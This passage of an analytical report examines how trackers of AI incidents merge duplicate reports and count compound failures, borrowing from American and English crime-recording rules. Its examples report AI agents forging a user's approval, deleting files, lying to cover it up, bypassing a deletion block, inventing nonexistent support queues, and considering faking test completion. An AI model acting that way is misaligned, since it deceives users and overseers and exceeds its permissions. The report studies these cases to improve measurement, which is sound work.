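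The same paper argues that because so many AI harms go unreported, even a database with some double-counting probably gives a reasonable lower bound. That may be true of the total, but comparisons between companies or types of failure are still unreliable, because double-counting is concentrated in the episodes that stay in the news longest.

The monitor can also make the opposite error and merge separate episodes, as it did when it created a single record for the Loss of Control Observatory's 306 incidents in July. The OECD's software classified that record, dated 29 August 2026, as an incident because the news article behind it described harms that had already happened. All 306 share one set of labels, including "psychological" harm. Any of them that received its own news coverage could also have a separate entry, so the same record can cause both undercounting and double-counting.

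The OECD's description of its tool as an "automated media discourse monitor" is fair, because the tool is better at showing which AI harms are in the news than at counting them.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pools records into 1,901 incidents, using a language model to decide which records match. The model is instructed to keep round-ups and articles about trends apart from reports of particular events, and to join records that describe the same occurrence or one continuous episode by the same system and actor. Investigations, lawsuits and other later developments count as part of the original incident, however long they take. When the model judges that two records match, two further runs check the pair without seeing the first verdict, and the majority decides. This protects against wrong merges but not missed ones, because pairs first judged to be different aren't rechecked.

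### Matching on who was involved

A tracker should match reports by the AI system, the actor (the particular agent, or whoever was running it), the time of the conduct and the affected party. It shouldn't require the reports to describe the same type of failure, or treat a shared type as evidence of a match.

This would have prevented the errors in CLTR's data. The posts about matplotlib describe different failures, but they involve the same agent and the same maintainer within a few days. The six deletions involved the same system but affected six different users. The two posts about Replit's database concern the same company's data, and the gap between them doesn't matter if the tracker uses the deletion date instead of the post dates.

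The affected party is often the most useful of the four, because a product name such as "Claude" covers millions of separate conversations. But it can be hard to identify. CLTR removes usernames and user IDs before anyone sees the posts, which protects privacy but makes it harder to tell users apart. A tracker could instead replace each username with a random code, which would still show when two posts came from the same person.

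One episode can also affect several parties, and two reports may name different ones. One article about the July attack might mention only Hugging Face, and another only the affected Modal customer. The tracker would then have to rely on the other three criteria. If the reports are too vague for that, it's better to keep two records marked as possible duplicates than to guess.

Round-ups need separate treatment. The tracker can attach a round-up to each incident it mentions and create new records only for episodes described in enough detail to match against other reports. The Observatory's announcement alone would then add nothing to the OECD's total.

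Merging can also lose information about the failures. After merging, CLTR chose one post to represent each group, usually the one with the highest score. The AI Incident Database's description of the matplotlib episode includes the blog post but not the resubmission. If a tracker merges two reports that describe different parts of one episode, the merged record should include the failures from both.

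Every tracker should keep a log of its merges and splits that records the reports involved, the reason and the date. Kumar and colleagues preserve the link from each candidate to its final record, so readers can check or undo a merge, and they never reuse an old identifier for a new record. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe their corrections, and without that description nobody outside CLTR could have noticed the problem with the Replit posts.

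A tracker should publish how its total changes under stricter and looser matching. CLTR's figures allow a rough comparison. Merging only posts with similar wording gives 809 incidents, and also merging on product and action gives 690, or 15% fewer. The published total of 698 is close to the looser end of that range.

A range doesn't show which end is closer to the truth. To find out, someone has to check a random sample of pairs by hand, including pairs that the software left separate, and report separately how many merges were wrong and how many duplicates the software missed. The two kinds of error can cancel out in the total. If a tracker wrongly merges ten pairs of incidents and misses ten duplicates, its total will be right, but its ranking of failures could still be wrong.

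## Listing every failure in the record

Once a tracker has merged the reports of an episode, somebody has to decide what to record. The simplest record has a short description and one label, such as "unauthorised deletion". It's quick to fill in, but it leaves out most of what happened in a compound episode. A tracker can instead list each failure separately and note who was involved in it, as NIBRS does. Most of NIBRS's design suits AI incidents.

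### How a NIBRS record is built

A full NIBRS report has up to six kinds of segment. Every segment carries the same incident number, which holds the report together.

| Segment | Main contents | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Incident number, date and hour | One |
| Offence | Type of offence, and whether the offender attempted or completed it | One to ten |
| Property | What the offender stole or damaged, and its value | Only for some offences, such as theft |
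| Victim | The offences against this victim, the offenders involved and the victim's relationship to them | At least one |
| Offender | Age, sex and race | At least one, even if unknown |
| Arrestee | Date of arrest and the offence behind it | None until there is an arrest |

The most useful links are in the victim segments, which list the offences each victim suffered and can also identify the offenders involved by number. The FBI's *National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS) Technical Specification Version 3.0* (2016) sets out automatic checks on these links. A report fails if an offence has no victim, or if a victim segment lists an offence that isn't in the report or an offender who has no segment. For offences with no particular victim, such as drug possession, the police enter "society" as the victim.

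The links between victims and offences also affect the offence count. A report can't contain two offence segments with the same code, so if a man assaults two people in one incident, the police enter a single assault segment. But the FBI counts one offence for each victim of a crime against a person, so an analyst has to count the victims linked to that segment to get the correct total of two assaults. Counting only the segments would give one.

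NIBRS treats everyone who acted in concert as having committed every offence in the incident, and doesn't connect individual offenders to individual offences. Even the FBI once misapplied this rule in its own training example, the first bar robbery described earlier. A 2021 correction, listed among the changes in the FBI's *2023.0 National Incident-Based Reporting System User Manual* (2023), connects both robbers to the victim through the rape, instead of only the one who committed it.

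Agents in one group may take part in different failures, as they did in the Hugging Face case, so a tracker of AI incidents needs to record which agents took part in each failure. NIBRS leaves out this kind of link. The tracker should also number the failures in order, because a single date and hour for the whole incident, which is all NIBRS gives, doesn't show their sequence.

### What the links add

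Suppose one agent deletes a customer's records and then tells the customer they are intact. Another agent lies to a manager to get a password and uses it to delete a customer's records. A tracker that only attaches labels would mark both incidents "unauthorised deletion" and "false statement". But the first lie hid the damage, and the second made the damage possible. A company could guard against the first kind of incident by checking the agent's claims against its logs, and against the second by changing how managers hand out passwords.

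With linked records, an analyst can find cases where a deletion was followed by a false statement to the person who lost the data, and cases where a false statement to someone else was followed by a deletion that relied on it. The analyst can also use the links to see how many people each failure affected, and whether one agent did everything or several shared the work.

Separate scores for overreach and deception, such as METR's, can't show whether an agent's deception was about the overreach, which matters for measuring scheming. An agent that openly exceeds its instructions and also exaggerates its test results would score on both, though it didn't hide the overreach, which is the more serious failure.

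### Several acts, or one act with several labels

An incident can have several labels because the agent did several wrong things, or because it did one wrong thing that fits several categories. Only the first is a compound episode in the ordinary sense, but a list of labels looks the same in both cases.

Adding up the rows in Shaffer Shane and colleagues' examples of scheming-related behaviour would not give an accurate count of wrong acts. In one example, an AI system that was blocked from deleting files found another way to delete them. The paper lists this case twice, once under misalignment and once as a possible sign of "goal guarding", which means protecting a goal from interference. The fake-approval episode involves at least three wrong acts but appears only once, under misalignment.

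A tracker can avoid this by giving each act its own line and allowing more than one failure type per line. Each line then counts as one failure, and the tracker can publish the number of failures separately from the number of type labels. The agent that found another way to delete files would have one failure with two types: getting round a restriction and unauthorised deletion.

In another of CLTR's examples, Grok, the AI model made by xAI, spent months telling a user about review queues, ticket numbers and human teams that didn't exist. As with the 400 database queries, the tracker can record repeated acts like these on one line, with the number of repetitions, if they are of the same type, affect the same party and serve the same end. Two lies about different matters should still get two lines, which NIBRS doesn't allow because it bans repeating an offence code.

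### Which failures absorb others

Some acts contain smaller wrongs that would inflate the total if the tracker listed them as well. The FBI has two rules for this.

The first concerns lesser-included offences, which form part of another offence. Every robbery involves taking property by force or threat, so the police report the robbery and leave out the theft and the assault inside it. If the robber also rapes the victim, the police report both offences, because rape isn't part of the definition of robbery.

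The second rule concerns mutually exclusive offences, which by definition can't both happen to the same victim. If an attacker beats someone to death, for example, the police report only the murder and not an aggravated assault. The FBI's *Mutually Exclusive Offenses for Error Code 478 Chart* (2015) marks the combinations that its system won't accept, and robbery rules out more offences than murder, rape or assault does.

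Both rules apply to each victim separately. A man who robs a bartender and punches a customer has committed a robbery and an assault, because the person he punched wasn't the person he robbed.

A tracker could use these equivalents for AI:

- **Leave out a failure that another one always contains.** An agent that writes an approval in its user's name has necessarily made a false statement about who wrote it. The tracker should record the approval and not add a false statement for the same message.
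- **Keep both types if either could happen without the other.** An agent can delete files without permission even when nothing blocks it, so getting round a block isn't part of the deletion.
- **If a failure develops into a worse one of the same kind, record the worse one.** If an agent says nothing about a deletion and later tells the same user that the files are safe, the tracker should record a false statement and leave out the earlier silence.
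- **Treat each affected party separately.** If the agent tells the user that the files are safe but says nothing to the developer, who also needed to know, both failures belong in the record.

Somebody has to decide in advance which failure types count as part of others. The number of pairs to consider grows quickly with the number of types, which is a good reason to start with a short list. Ten types make 45 pairs, and the 71 offences for which the FBI wants full reports make 2,485.

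Absorption can also hide failures. If the tracker records each forged approval but not the false statement inside it, a search for "false statement" will miss those cases. The tracker should therefore group both kinds of failure under a broader category, such as deception, so that the deception total includes them all.

### The fake-approval episode as a linked record

The incident record would start with an identifier, the AI system (Claude), the agent and the affected user. The failures would follow.

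| Field | Failure 1 | Failure 2 | Failure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Wrote a message approving the deployment, as if from the user | Deployed the site and deleted files in the process | Told the user that the approval had come from them |
| Failure type | Approval written in the user's name | Unauthorised deployment; unauthorised deletion | False statement to the user |
| Affected party | The user | The user; effect on the site's visitors unknown | The user |
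| Attempted or completed | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| Connection | Made failure 2 possible | Relied on failure 1 | Concealed failure 1 |
| Evidence | One post on X with an image or a shared chat | The same post | The same post |
| Suspected cause | Unknown; possibly confusion about who wrote the text | Unknown; possibly treated its own text as permission | Unknown; possibly a sincere mistake |

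This record counts as one incident, three failures and four failure types. The deployment and the deletion are on one line because CLTR's summary doesn't show that they were separate acts. If a log showed that Claude had deleted the files with a separate command, the tracker could split the line, which would raise the number of failures to four.

"Completed" needs a definition for each failure type. A false statement could count as complete when the agent makes it or only when somebody believes it. The first is easier to establish, and it matches how the FBI handles assault. Police report every assault as completed, and they report an attempted murder as an aggravated assault. A note on the outcome can include whether the user believed Claude.

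An attempt is different from a plan. The FBI's manual counts two teenagers as attempting arson if a witness scares them off while they are trying to set fire to a building, but it puts people who only conspire to commit murder in a catch-all category. In one of CLTR's cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 left all 567 questions of a test blank and then considered faking its completion. The tracker should record the fakery only if the model attempted it. Otherwise, models whose reasoning is published would seem to misbehave more than models whose reasoning is hidden.

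The suspected cause has its own field because it's the least certain part of the record. The message Claude wrote began, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is." This reads like a reply to a question about changes to the site. Claude may have asked that question, generated the answer itself, and then mistaken its own text for the user's. In that case, its later claim about who wrote the message would still be false, but it wouldn't be a lie, and there would be much less reason to call the episode scheming. Alternatively, Claude may have invented the approval to get past a check.

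The three acts are the same either way, so the failure types should describe conduct and leave out motive. "Approval written in the user's name" is therefore a better label than "forgery". The tracker's maintainers can then revise the cause without rewriting the list of failures.

Sometimes it will turn out that an act didn't happen or wasn't wrong. For example, the user may have written the approval and forgotten. Police can mark an offence as "unfounded" when they find that no crime occurred. A tracker can likewise mark a single failure as unfounded and keep the rest of the record.

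### What trackers and researchers record now

None of the AI sources below uses a fully linked record, although several go further than a single label.

CLTR's software gives each post an overall score for evidence of scheming and also rates misalignment, covertness and harm separately, on scales that start at "none". The separate ratings are more useful than the overall score for finding compound episodes, because readers can use them to find posts that involve both misalignment and covertness. But they can't show whether one act was both misaligned and covert or whether the agent did two different things. Only the short summary of each post describes the acts.

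The overall score cannot replace a count of failures. The scoring instructions are written so that a well-documented minor incident can outscore a dramatic one with little evidence. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored five and 152 scored six, so almost all have one of two adjacent scores, however many failures they contain.

The Agent Incident Registry allows several codes for each record. Kumar and colleagues take the codes from a list of ten risks for AI agents by OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. The list applies to 451 of their 487 records. Those 451 records have 964 codes in total, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 of the records have more than one code. The registry marks the first code as primary, so an analyst who needs a single label can use it without losing the others.

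The codes describe mechanisms, and they overlap, so 2.14 does not measure the number of failures in a typical incident. If a malicious email tricks an assistant into misusing a tool, that single act could count as both "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Tool Misuse and Exploitation". But an agent that wipes a database and lies about it might receive only one code for two acts, because "Rogue Agents" covers both harmful and deceptive behaviour. Software rules added many of the codes, including all the codes on 175 records. Kumar and colleagues say that the codes are for finding cases and checking what safety tests cover, and that they don't show how common each risk is.

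Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied 150 failures of AI systems in commercial and open-source use. "Compound" here refers to systems made of several components, such as a search tool and a language model, not to compound episodes. They sorted the incidents into five categories of 38, 31, 29, 28 and 24, which add up to 150. The percentages for the 23 narrower failure modes also add up to 100. Paul and Nandy don't mention a limit of one label per incident, but these totals strongly suggest that they used one.

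Paul and Nandy chose the label according to where the failure began. In one case, a company's software rebuilt a search index in a way that no longer matched its queries. The search tool returned irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers based on them for nine days before a user complained. They counted this as a retrieval failure, although the user saw a bad answer. This suits engineers who want to fix the original fault, but it undercounts later failures. They report that in 34% of the incidents, a failure in one component grew worse as it passed through others.

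Labelling each episode by its first failure would be especially misleading about deception by AI agents. Agents often lie to cover up something they have already done, so the lie would rarely come first and would mostly be missing from the statistics.

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) seems to provide a figure for failures per incident. It reports 378 problem tasks in 179 incidents from the AI Incident Database, or about 2.1 per incident. It describes the AI in all of these as misaligned, but in a special sense of the word.

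Researchers asked 202 workers what traits an AI system should have for particular tasks, using 12 pairs of opposites such as "practical" and "imaginative". They then used a language model to read news reports of each incident and judge whether the AI had shown the trait workers didn't want, and whether the incident would have happened without it. For example, lawyers wanted a practical tool for legal research, and a South African legal team got one that invented case law. That's closer to a poor match between a tool and a job than to an agent acting against its user's wishes.

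The 2.1 is also an average of affected tasks, not acts. If a lawyer uses a tool for both research and drafting and it invents a case, that one mistake can affect two tasks. The average is almost identical to the Registry's 2.14, but this looks like a coincidence, since the Registry's figure is based on overlapping codes.

None of these studies measures how many separate wrong acts a typical AI incident contains. METR's list of deliberate misconduct is still the best evidence that many incidents contain more than one type of failure. A tracker that listed each act separately could calculate the typical number per incident from its own records.

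### Whether people can apply the labels consistently

One objection to detailed records is that AI failures have no equivalent of the criminal code that police use to decide whether an act meets the definition of burglary. "Manipulation", "deception" and "getting round a restriction" have no agreed definitions, and they overlap.

This is a serious problem, but the FBI didn't start with a finished national list either. State laws define crimes differently, so the FBI wrote general definitions for police to translate state offences into. These definitions aren't used to decide what anyone is charged with. The list has kept changing. According to Hanson, the move from the SRS to NIBRS increased the number of offences from 30 to 84. The FBI dropped three minor ones in 2021, including drunkenness, which left 81. *UCR Quarterly* (2025), a newsletter about the national crime statistics, describes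 plans to add swatting (making a false emergency call to send armed police to somebody's address).

A tracker can work the same way. It needs perhaps ten failure types, each with a definition, an example that qualifies and a similar one that doesn't. It should also number each version of the list, so analysts know which definitions applied to a record. Kumar and colleagues provide a useful model by stating the minimum evidence each of their codes requires. Overlap between types does less harm once the tracker counts acts separately, because giving the same act a second label no longer adds a failure.

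Another objection is that coders will disagree more as the labels become finer. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the proportion of cases on which two coders agree and c is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two coders each mark 10% of incidents as deceptive and agree on 90% of all incidents. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only 0.44. Correcting for chance matters for fine labels because most of them are rare, so coders can agree nearly all the time by leaving them blank.

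The available studies give fairly high figures, but they don't test the objection well.

| Source | What the people coded | Agreement between them |
|---|---|---|
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Overall scheming score, 52 posts | 0.70 (a version of kappa that penalises large differences more) |
| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | Whether the incident happened at work | 0.79 |
| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | Which tasks involved AI | 0.89 |
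| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | Which unwanted traits the AI showed | 0.87 |
| Paul and Nandy | Failure modes, 150 incidents | 0.84, after two rounds of resolving differences |
| Kumar and colleagues | All labels, 487 records | Not measured |

In De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues' study, the researchers agreed more on detailed questions about tasks and traits than on a broad one. They answered the broad question themselves, but for the detailed ones they judged whether a language model had answered correctly. It's probably easier to agree when both people start from the same answer, which may explain the difference. Paul and Nandy measured agreement only after their coders had worked through their differences. Kumar and colleagues rightly didn't report an agreement score, because the second person who checked every record could see the first person's labels.

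The objection is partly right. If each fine label belongs to one broad label, the proportion of cases on which two people agree can only stay the same or fall as the labels get finer, because people who choose the same fine label also agree on the broad one. But a tracker can collect fine labels and publish broad ones. NIBRS has eight kinds of larceny, including pocket-picking and purse-snatching. If two officers disagree about which of these happened, the total for larceny is still right. Nobody can recover the detail later if the officer recorded only "larceny".

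Links may cause more disagreement than labels, as the FBI's mistake about the bar robbery suggests. A tracker should have two people independently code a sample of about 50 incidents and compare their results separately for the number of acts, the broad type, the fine type and the links. If they often disagree about the number of acts, the tracker shouldn't publish a total for failures until it has improved its instructions.

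Language models could do some of this coding. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with CLTR's human consensus at 0.77, higher than the two humans' agreement with each other. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues report 0.97 for their model's coding of tasks, but they reached it by revising their instructions and retesting on the same 100 incidents, so the model might do worse on new ones. CLTR's test covered only the overall score, so it doesn't show that a model can separate acts or link them to the right people.

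### The cost of a longer form

Detailed records take longer to fill in, and people may respond by filing fewer of them. The FBI's move to NIBRS is the clearest warning. When it stopped accepting summary reports in 2021, nearly 40% of police agencies, including the New York and Los Angeles police departments, sent it no data for that year, which left large gaps in the national figures. The FBI accepted summary reports again for 2022, and coverage recovered to more than 90% of the population.

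Some of the agencies had gone back to the old system, so the recovery doesn't show that they had mastered the new one. NIBRS data come from the records systems that police use for their own work, so an agency with unsuitable software had to change it and then get the FBI's certification. The fall therefore doesn't show that officers refused to fill in a longer form. Even after the switch, agencies have to update their systems each time NIBRS changes, according to *UCR Quarterly*.

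Most AI trackers keep their records in one central database, so they would avoid much of the cost that police agencies face. But a company that reports incidents from its own software would face the same costs as a police agency, so the tracker should be able to add a failure type without changing the rest of the form.

The person who reports an episode doesn't have to code the failures either. People who post on X about an agent's behaviour don't fill in a form, and CLTR's software codes their posts. A tracker that takes direct reports could ask only for what happened, when, which AI system was involved, and any screenshots or logs. Its staff can then list the failures and contact the reporter if something is unclear. However, the staff may be tempted to cut corners, as some interviewers for the American crime survey apparently were.

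Asking for less detail also helps. The FBI wants full reports for only 71 of its 81 offences. For the other ten, such as disorderly conduct, police report only arrests. A tracker could likewise list every failure in incidents that involve serious harm or deception, and use a short record for the rest.

Some fields aren't worth including because the information is rarely available. Kumar and colleagues couldn't determine what level of access the agent's tools had in any of their 487 records. In 390 of them, the sources didn't show how the safeguards had performed. Anyone running a tracker should test its form on a few dozen old incidents before adopting it, and drop the fields that nearly always stay empty.

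Short records need a clear mark showing that nobody has listed their failures. Otherwise, an analyst will read a record with one label as an incident with one failure. If a tracker holds 100 full records averaging three failures each and 100 short ones with one label each, the apparent average is two. The true average could still be three, because short records can leave out failures.

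## Reducing an episode to its most serious failure

A full record of every failure is awkward to chart, because the shares of different incident types add up to 100% only if each incident has one type. The usual solution is to label each incident by its most serious failure and leave out the rest. American police counted crimes this way for 90 years, and researchers have measured how much the method left out.

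### The order of offences

The SRS hierarchy ranked seven offences from most to least serious: murder, rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary, larceny (theft) and motor vehicle theft.

The FBI's *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics, 2019* gives the example of two men who meet a woman in a park. One holds her at gunpoint and takes her wallet, and the other rapes her. Under the SRS, the police would count one rape and no robbery, though they would report the value of the stolen property separately.

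The rule removed lesser offences, not extra victims. If one attacker killed two people, the police still reported two murders.

Arson and human trafficking were exceptions to the hierarchy. According to the FBI's *Conversion of NIBRS Data to SRS* (2012), police always reported these offences and then applied the hierarchy to any others. If someone killed a person and set fire to the victim's house, police therefore reported one murder and one arson.

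The bottom of the order was less clear. Both FBI documents put larceny above motor vehicle theft. *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics* (Rantala, 2000), a study for the Bureau of Justice Statistics, puts motor vehicle theft above larceny and says that some agencies had the two in the wrong order. *Offenses Known and Clearances by Arrest*, a chapter of an online guide to the FBI's data, adds that FBI documentation exempts motor vehicle theft from the rule. So agencies didn't all apply the same order, even though the national system had a written one.

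### How much the rule hid

An analyst can count every offence in NIBRS records, then apply the hierarchy rule to the same records and compare the totals. The table shows how much each total rises when all offences count.

| Offence | Rantala, 1991–96 | FBI, 2014 | FBI, 2019 | *Offenses Known and Clearances by Arrest*, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rape | About 1% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.01% |
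| Robbery | About 1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Aggravated assault | About 1% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Burglary | −0.5% | 1.0% | −2.2% | 1.7% |
| Larceny | 3.4% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 4.5% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Rantala's figures are averages for 1,131 police agencies in nine states. No agency served more than 250,000 people. The 2014 column comes from the FBI's *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics* (2015), which covers about 4.8 million incidents. Of these, 10.6% involved more than one offence, compared with 11.6% of incidents in 2019. Counting every offence raised the 2014 total for the seven types by 2.1%.

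The FBI's counts for 2014 give 0.8% for burglary and 3.0% for motor vehicle theft, slightly different from the percentages the FBI printed. The two falls in burglary come from how the systems count break-ins, not from the hierarchy. If a thief breaks into several storage units, the SRS counts each unit, while NIBRS can count one burglary.

The 2019 figure for rape looks wrong. The FBI says the rule removed 1,384 rapes because a murder happened in the same incident. The data included only 6,590 murders, so that would be about one such rape for every five murders. The 2014 analysis found 12 such rapes in total.

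Part of the rise in larceny comes from overcounting in the detailed records. In three of Rantala's nine states, counting every offence in an incident, rather than only the most serious, raised the larceny count by an average of 19.1%. Police there often listed a larceny alongside a burglary, sometimes because state law required it, although the FBI's definition of burglary already includes the theft. A tracker of AI misbehaviour would have the same problem without rules for when one failure already includes another. The single label would then appear to hide failures that were never separate.

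The averages also hide large differences between small agencies. Rantala gives the example of a town with two robberies in a year, one of which also involved a murder. The town has one robbery under the hierarchy rule and two without it, a difference of 100%. Many AI trackers have only a few cases of each type, so they should publish the counts as well as the percentages.

### Why failures low in the order lose most

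A single-label count misses a failure only when a higher-ranked type occurs in the same incident. The undercount is therefore easy to calculate:

undercount of a type = incidents with that type and a higher-ranked type / all incidents with that type

Rantala found 40,667 incidents in 1996 that involved a motor vehicle theft, excluding those with several victims or offenders. In 990 of them (2.4%), there was also a higher-ranking offence, so counting only the highest-ranking offence in each incident leaves out those vehicle thefts.

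The percentages in the table are slightly larger than the undercount because they are the missing cases divided by the reduced total. If the undercount is u, counting everything raises the total by u/(1 − u). The two figures are almost the same when u is small, but with an undercount of 50%, the true total is double the published one.

The formula explains why the losses are concentrated among the lowest-ranked crimes. Murder can't lose any cases, rape can lose them only to murder, and motor vehicle theft can lose them to every crime ranked above it.

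Rantala's data also show how much the ranking affects the count. Another 1,116 vehicle thefts occurred alongside larceny and no other listed offence. The rule didn't hide these because Rantala ranked vehicle theft just above larceny. If larceny ranked higher, as it does in the FBI's documents, the rule would hide 2,106 vehicle thefts, or 5.2%, more than double the number hidden under Rantala's ranking.

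### Whether the rule would matter for AI

*Offenses Known and Clearances by Arrest* calls criticism of the hierarchy rule "overblown" because about 90% of incidents involve only one crime, and the figures miss far more crime through victims not reporting it than through the rule. This is a good defence of the rule for the seven offences it covered, but it doesn't apply to AI.

The rule affected only 1.1% of incidents in 2014, although 10.6% involved several offences. One reason is that the SRS counted few types of offence. It didn't count vandalism or fraud, for example, so the rule couldn't leave them out. NIBRS had 49 offences that year. Based on the FBI's figures, keeping only one offence per incident from that whole list would have dropped about 560,000 of the 5.3 million offences that police recorded, or 10.6%. An AI tracker that gives every incident one label is more like this second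 case, because it chooses from its whole list of failure types.

AI episodes also seem to involve several failures much more often. In METR's list of deliberate misconduct, 25 of the 44 cases involve both overreach and deception. If overreach ranked higher, a single-label count would lose the deception in all 25. Even if the other 19 cases all involved deception alone, the count would miss 57% of the deceptive cases. The share would probably be lower in a less selective list, but it would have to be far lower to match the losses in crime statistics.

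A type of failure can disappear from the counts even when few episodes involve several failures. The undercount depends on how often that type occurs alongside something worse. Concealing damage is an extreme example because it always occurs alongside damage. If damage always ranks as more serious, the published count of cover-ups will be zero no matter how many occurred.

### One hundred episodes, six rankings

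Suppose a tracker has 100 episodes with three possible failure types: destructive action, getting round a restriction, and a false statement.

| Failure types in the episode | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Destructive action only | 20 |
| Getting round a restriction only | 15 |
| False statement only | 30 |
| Destructive action and getting round a restriction | 10 |
| Destructive action and false statement | 12 |
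| Getting round a restriction and false statement | 8 |
| All three | 5 |

These numbers are invented. Only 35 of the episodes are compound, a smaller share than in METR's list. Each of the six ways to rank the three types gives a different set of totals.

| Ranking, most serious first | Destructive action | Getting round a restriction | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking, every type counts | 47 | 38 | **55** |
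| Destruction, restriction, falsehood | **47** | 23 | 30 |
| Destruction, falsehood, restriction | **47** | 15 | 38 |
| Restriction, destruction, falsehood | 32 | **38** | 30 |
| Restriction, falsehood, destruction | 20 | 38 | **42** |
| Falsehood, destruction, restriction | 30 | 15 | **55** |
| Falsehood, restriction, destruction | 20 | 25 | **55** |

Any of the three types of failure can come out as the most common, depending on how the tracker ranks their seriousness. Getting round a restriction is the rarest when the tracker counts every type in an episode, but the most common under one of the rankings. If the tracker ranks destruction as most serious and false statements as least serious, it misses 25 of the 55 episodes with a false statement (45%). A reader would then conclude that AI systems destroy things more often than they say false things, when the opposite is true.

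The tracker could always report false statements, as the police did with arson. If destruction ranked above getting round a restriction, the totals would be 47, 23 and 55. This corrects the count of false statements but still hides 15 of the 38 cases of getting round a restriction. The totals also add up to 125 for 100 episodes, so they can't be read as shares of a whole, which was the main advantage of a single label.

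### Choosing what counts as most serious

A tracker could rank failures by the harm they do. This would be easy for readers to understand and would resemble the police order. In the fake-approval episode, the label would be unauthorised deletion. But the harm from an AI failure depends heavily on circumstances. Deleting a database is a disaster for a company without backups but a nuisance for one that can restore it in ten minutes. Ranking types of failure by their typical harm will sometimes put a trivial deletion above a damaging lie. If the tracker instead ranks each case by its actual harm, the same conduct will get different labels depending on circumstances such as whether the victim had backups.

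A tracker could instead rank failures by the worse failures they may signal. Deceiving the people who oversee an AI system might come first, even if it does no damage, because it makes every other failure harder to find. The tracker would then label the fake-approval episode "approval written in the user's name". This ranking suits a tracker concerned with misalignment, but it relies on a theory about which failures lead to worse ones, and people disagree about that. It also gives great weight to acts that may be innocent. If Claude had confused its own text with the user's, the ranking would put that mistake above the loss of the files.

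Legal duties might seem to offer a ranking that nobody at the tracker has to invent. Sidhu and colleagues set out the deadlines for reporting serious incidents under the EU's AI Act:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for the rest, which include serious harm to health, property or the environment and breaches of fundamental rights

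Ranking severity by the deadlines would put a long power cut above a death. The deadlines make more sense as a ranking of urgency, since the authorities may be able to limit the damage from a power cut if they hear about it quickly. Every category also depends on the harm done, so the ranking leaves out an agent's deception unless it leads to such harm.

California's SB 53 has four categories of "critical safety incident":

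- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or changing or stealing them, if it results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

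The last category doesn't require harm, but it excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. New York has adopted the same definition. The four categories aren't ranked by seriousness. A developer has 15 days to report an incident in any category, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident can fit more than one category, for instance if a model deceives its developer, escapes control and injures someone.

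Both laws work better as thresholds than as rankings, and most of what AI trackers collect would fall below them. The fake-approval episode would probably fall below them too, because the user lost website files and any deception was aimed at the user rather than the developer. A tracker should use a separate field to record which legal categories an incident appears to meet, and base its headline label on something else.

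The remaining criteria are harm and warning value, and the choice between them should depend on the tracker's purpose. A tracker of harm to the public should rank failures by typical harm, and one meant to detect scheming should rank deception and evasion of oversight highest. Both should publish their ranking and the reasons for it.

### The principal-crime rule in England and Wales

England and Wales tightened their hierarchy rule while the United States was giving up its own. Before 2023, the police could count up to two crimes when a victim reported several by the same offender. Since then they have generally counted one, the "principal crime". *Outcomes for Recorded Crimes* (2026), guidance from April of that year, still has a section on the principal crime.

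*Crime Recording Rules for Front line Officers and Staff* (2025) applies the rule to crimes that the same offender or group commits against the same victim, if the police learn of them all at once. The rule therefore leaves out fewer crimes than the SRS rule when an incident has several victims. If a man robs one person and stabs another, the SRS would count only the robbery, while police in England would count a crime for each victim.

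Violent crimes generally rank above property crimes, and after that the police compare maximum sentences. As in the SRS, there are exceptions. For example, police record both modern slavery and the most serious other offence against the victim.

The rules make another exception for what they call conduct crimes, such as stalking, harassment and controlling behaviour, which consist of a pattern of acts. These usually outrank single offences that carry longer sentences. For example, controlling or coercive behaviour carries up to five years in prison, but it takes precedence over a sexual assault on someone aged 13 or over, which carries up to ten. A tracker could do the same. Grok's months of messages about review queues that didn't exist might deserve a higher rank than one bad deletion, although no single message did much damage.

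The government's announcement of the 2023 change, *Police given more time to focus on solving crimes and protecting public* (2023), presented it as a way to reduce paperwork. It cited an estimate that the police spent 443,000 hours a year on unnecessary forms and administration, but that figure covers several changes to recording, so the time saved by counting one crime instead of two is unknown.

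Domestic abuse is a hard test for such a rule, because victims often report several offences by one person. Nicole Jacobs, the Domestic Abuse Commissioner (2024), predicted in a letter to the policing minister that recorded domestic abuse crime would fall by around half over time, with no real fall in reports to the police. Three months later, the Domestic Abuse Commissioner's *Nearly eighteen thousand domestic abuse crimes missing from statistics* (2024) reported that police had recorded 17,600 fewer such crimes than in the same quarter a year earlier, a fall of 7%.

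That is much less than half, though the rules had been in force for only about six months. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the principal-crime rule, because the government raised the threshold for recording abusive messages at the same time. Recorded offences involving such messages, which domestic abuse victims commonly report, fell by 26%. The Office for National Statistics said only that changes in recording might explain part of the fall in crime.

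If the tracker counts up to two failure types per episode, the total for the 100 invented episodes is 135. If it switches to counting only the most serious, the total falls by 26% to 100, even though the AI systems' behaviour hasn't changed.

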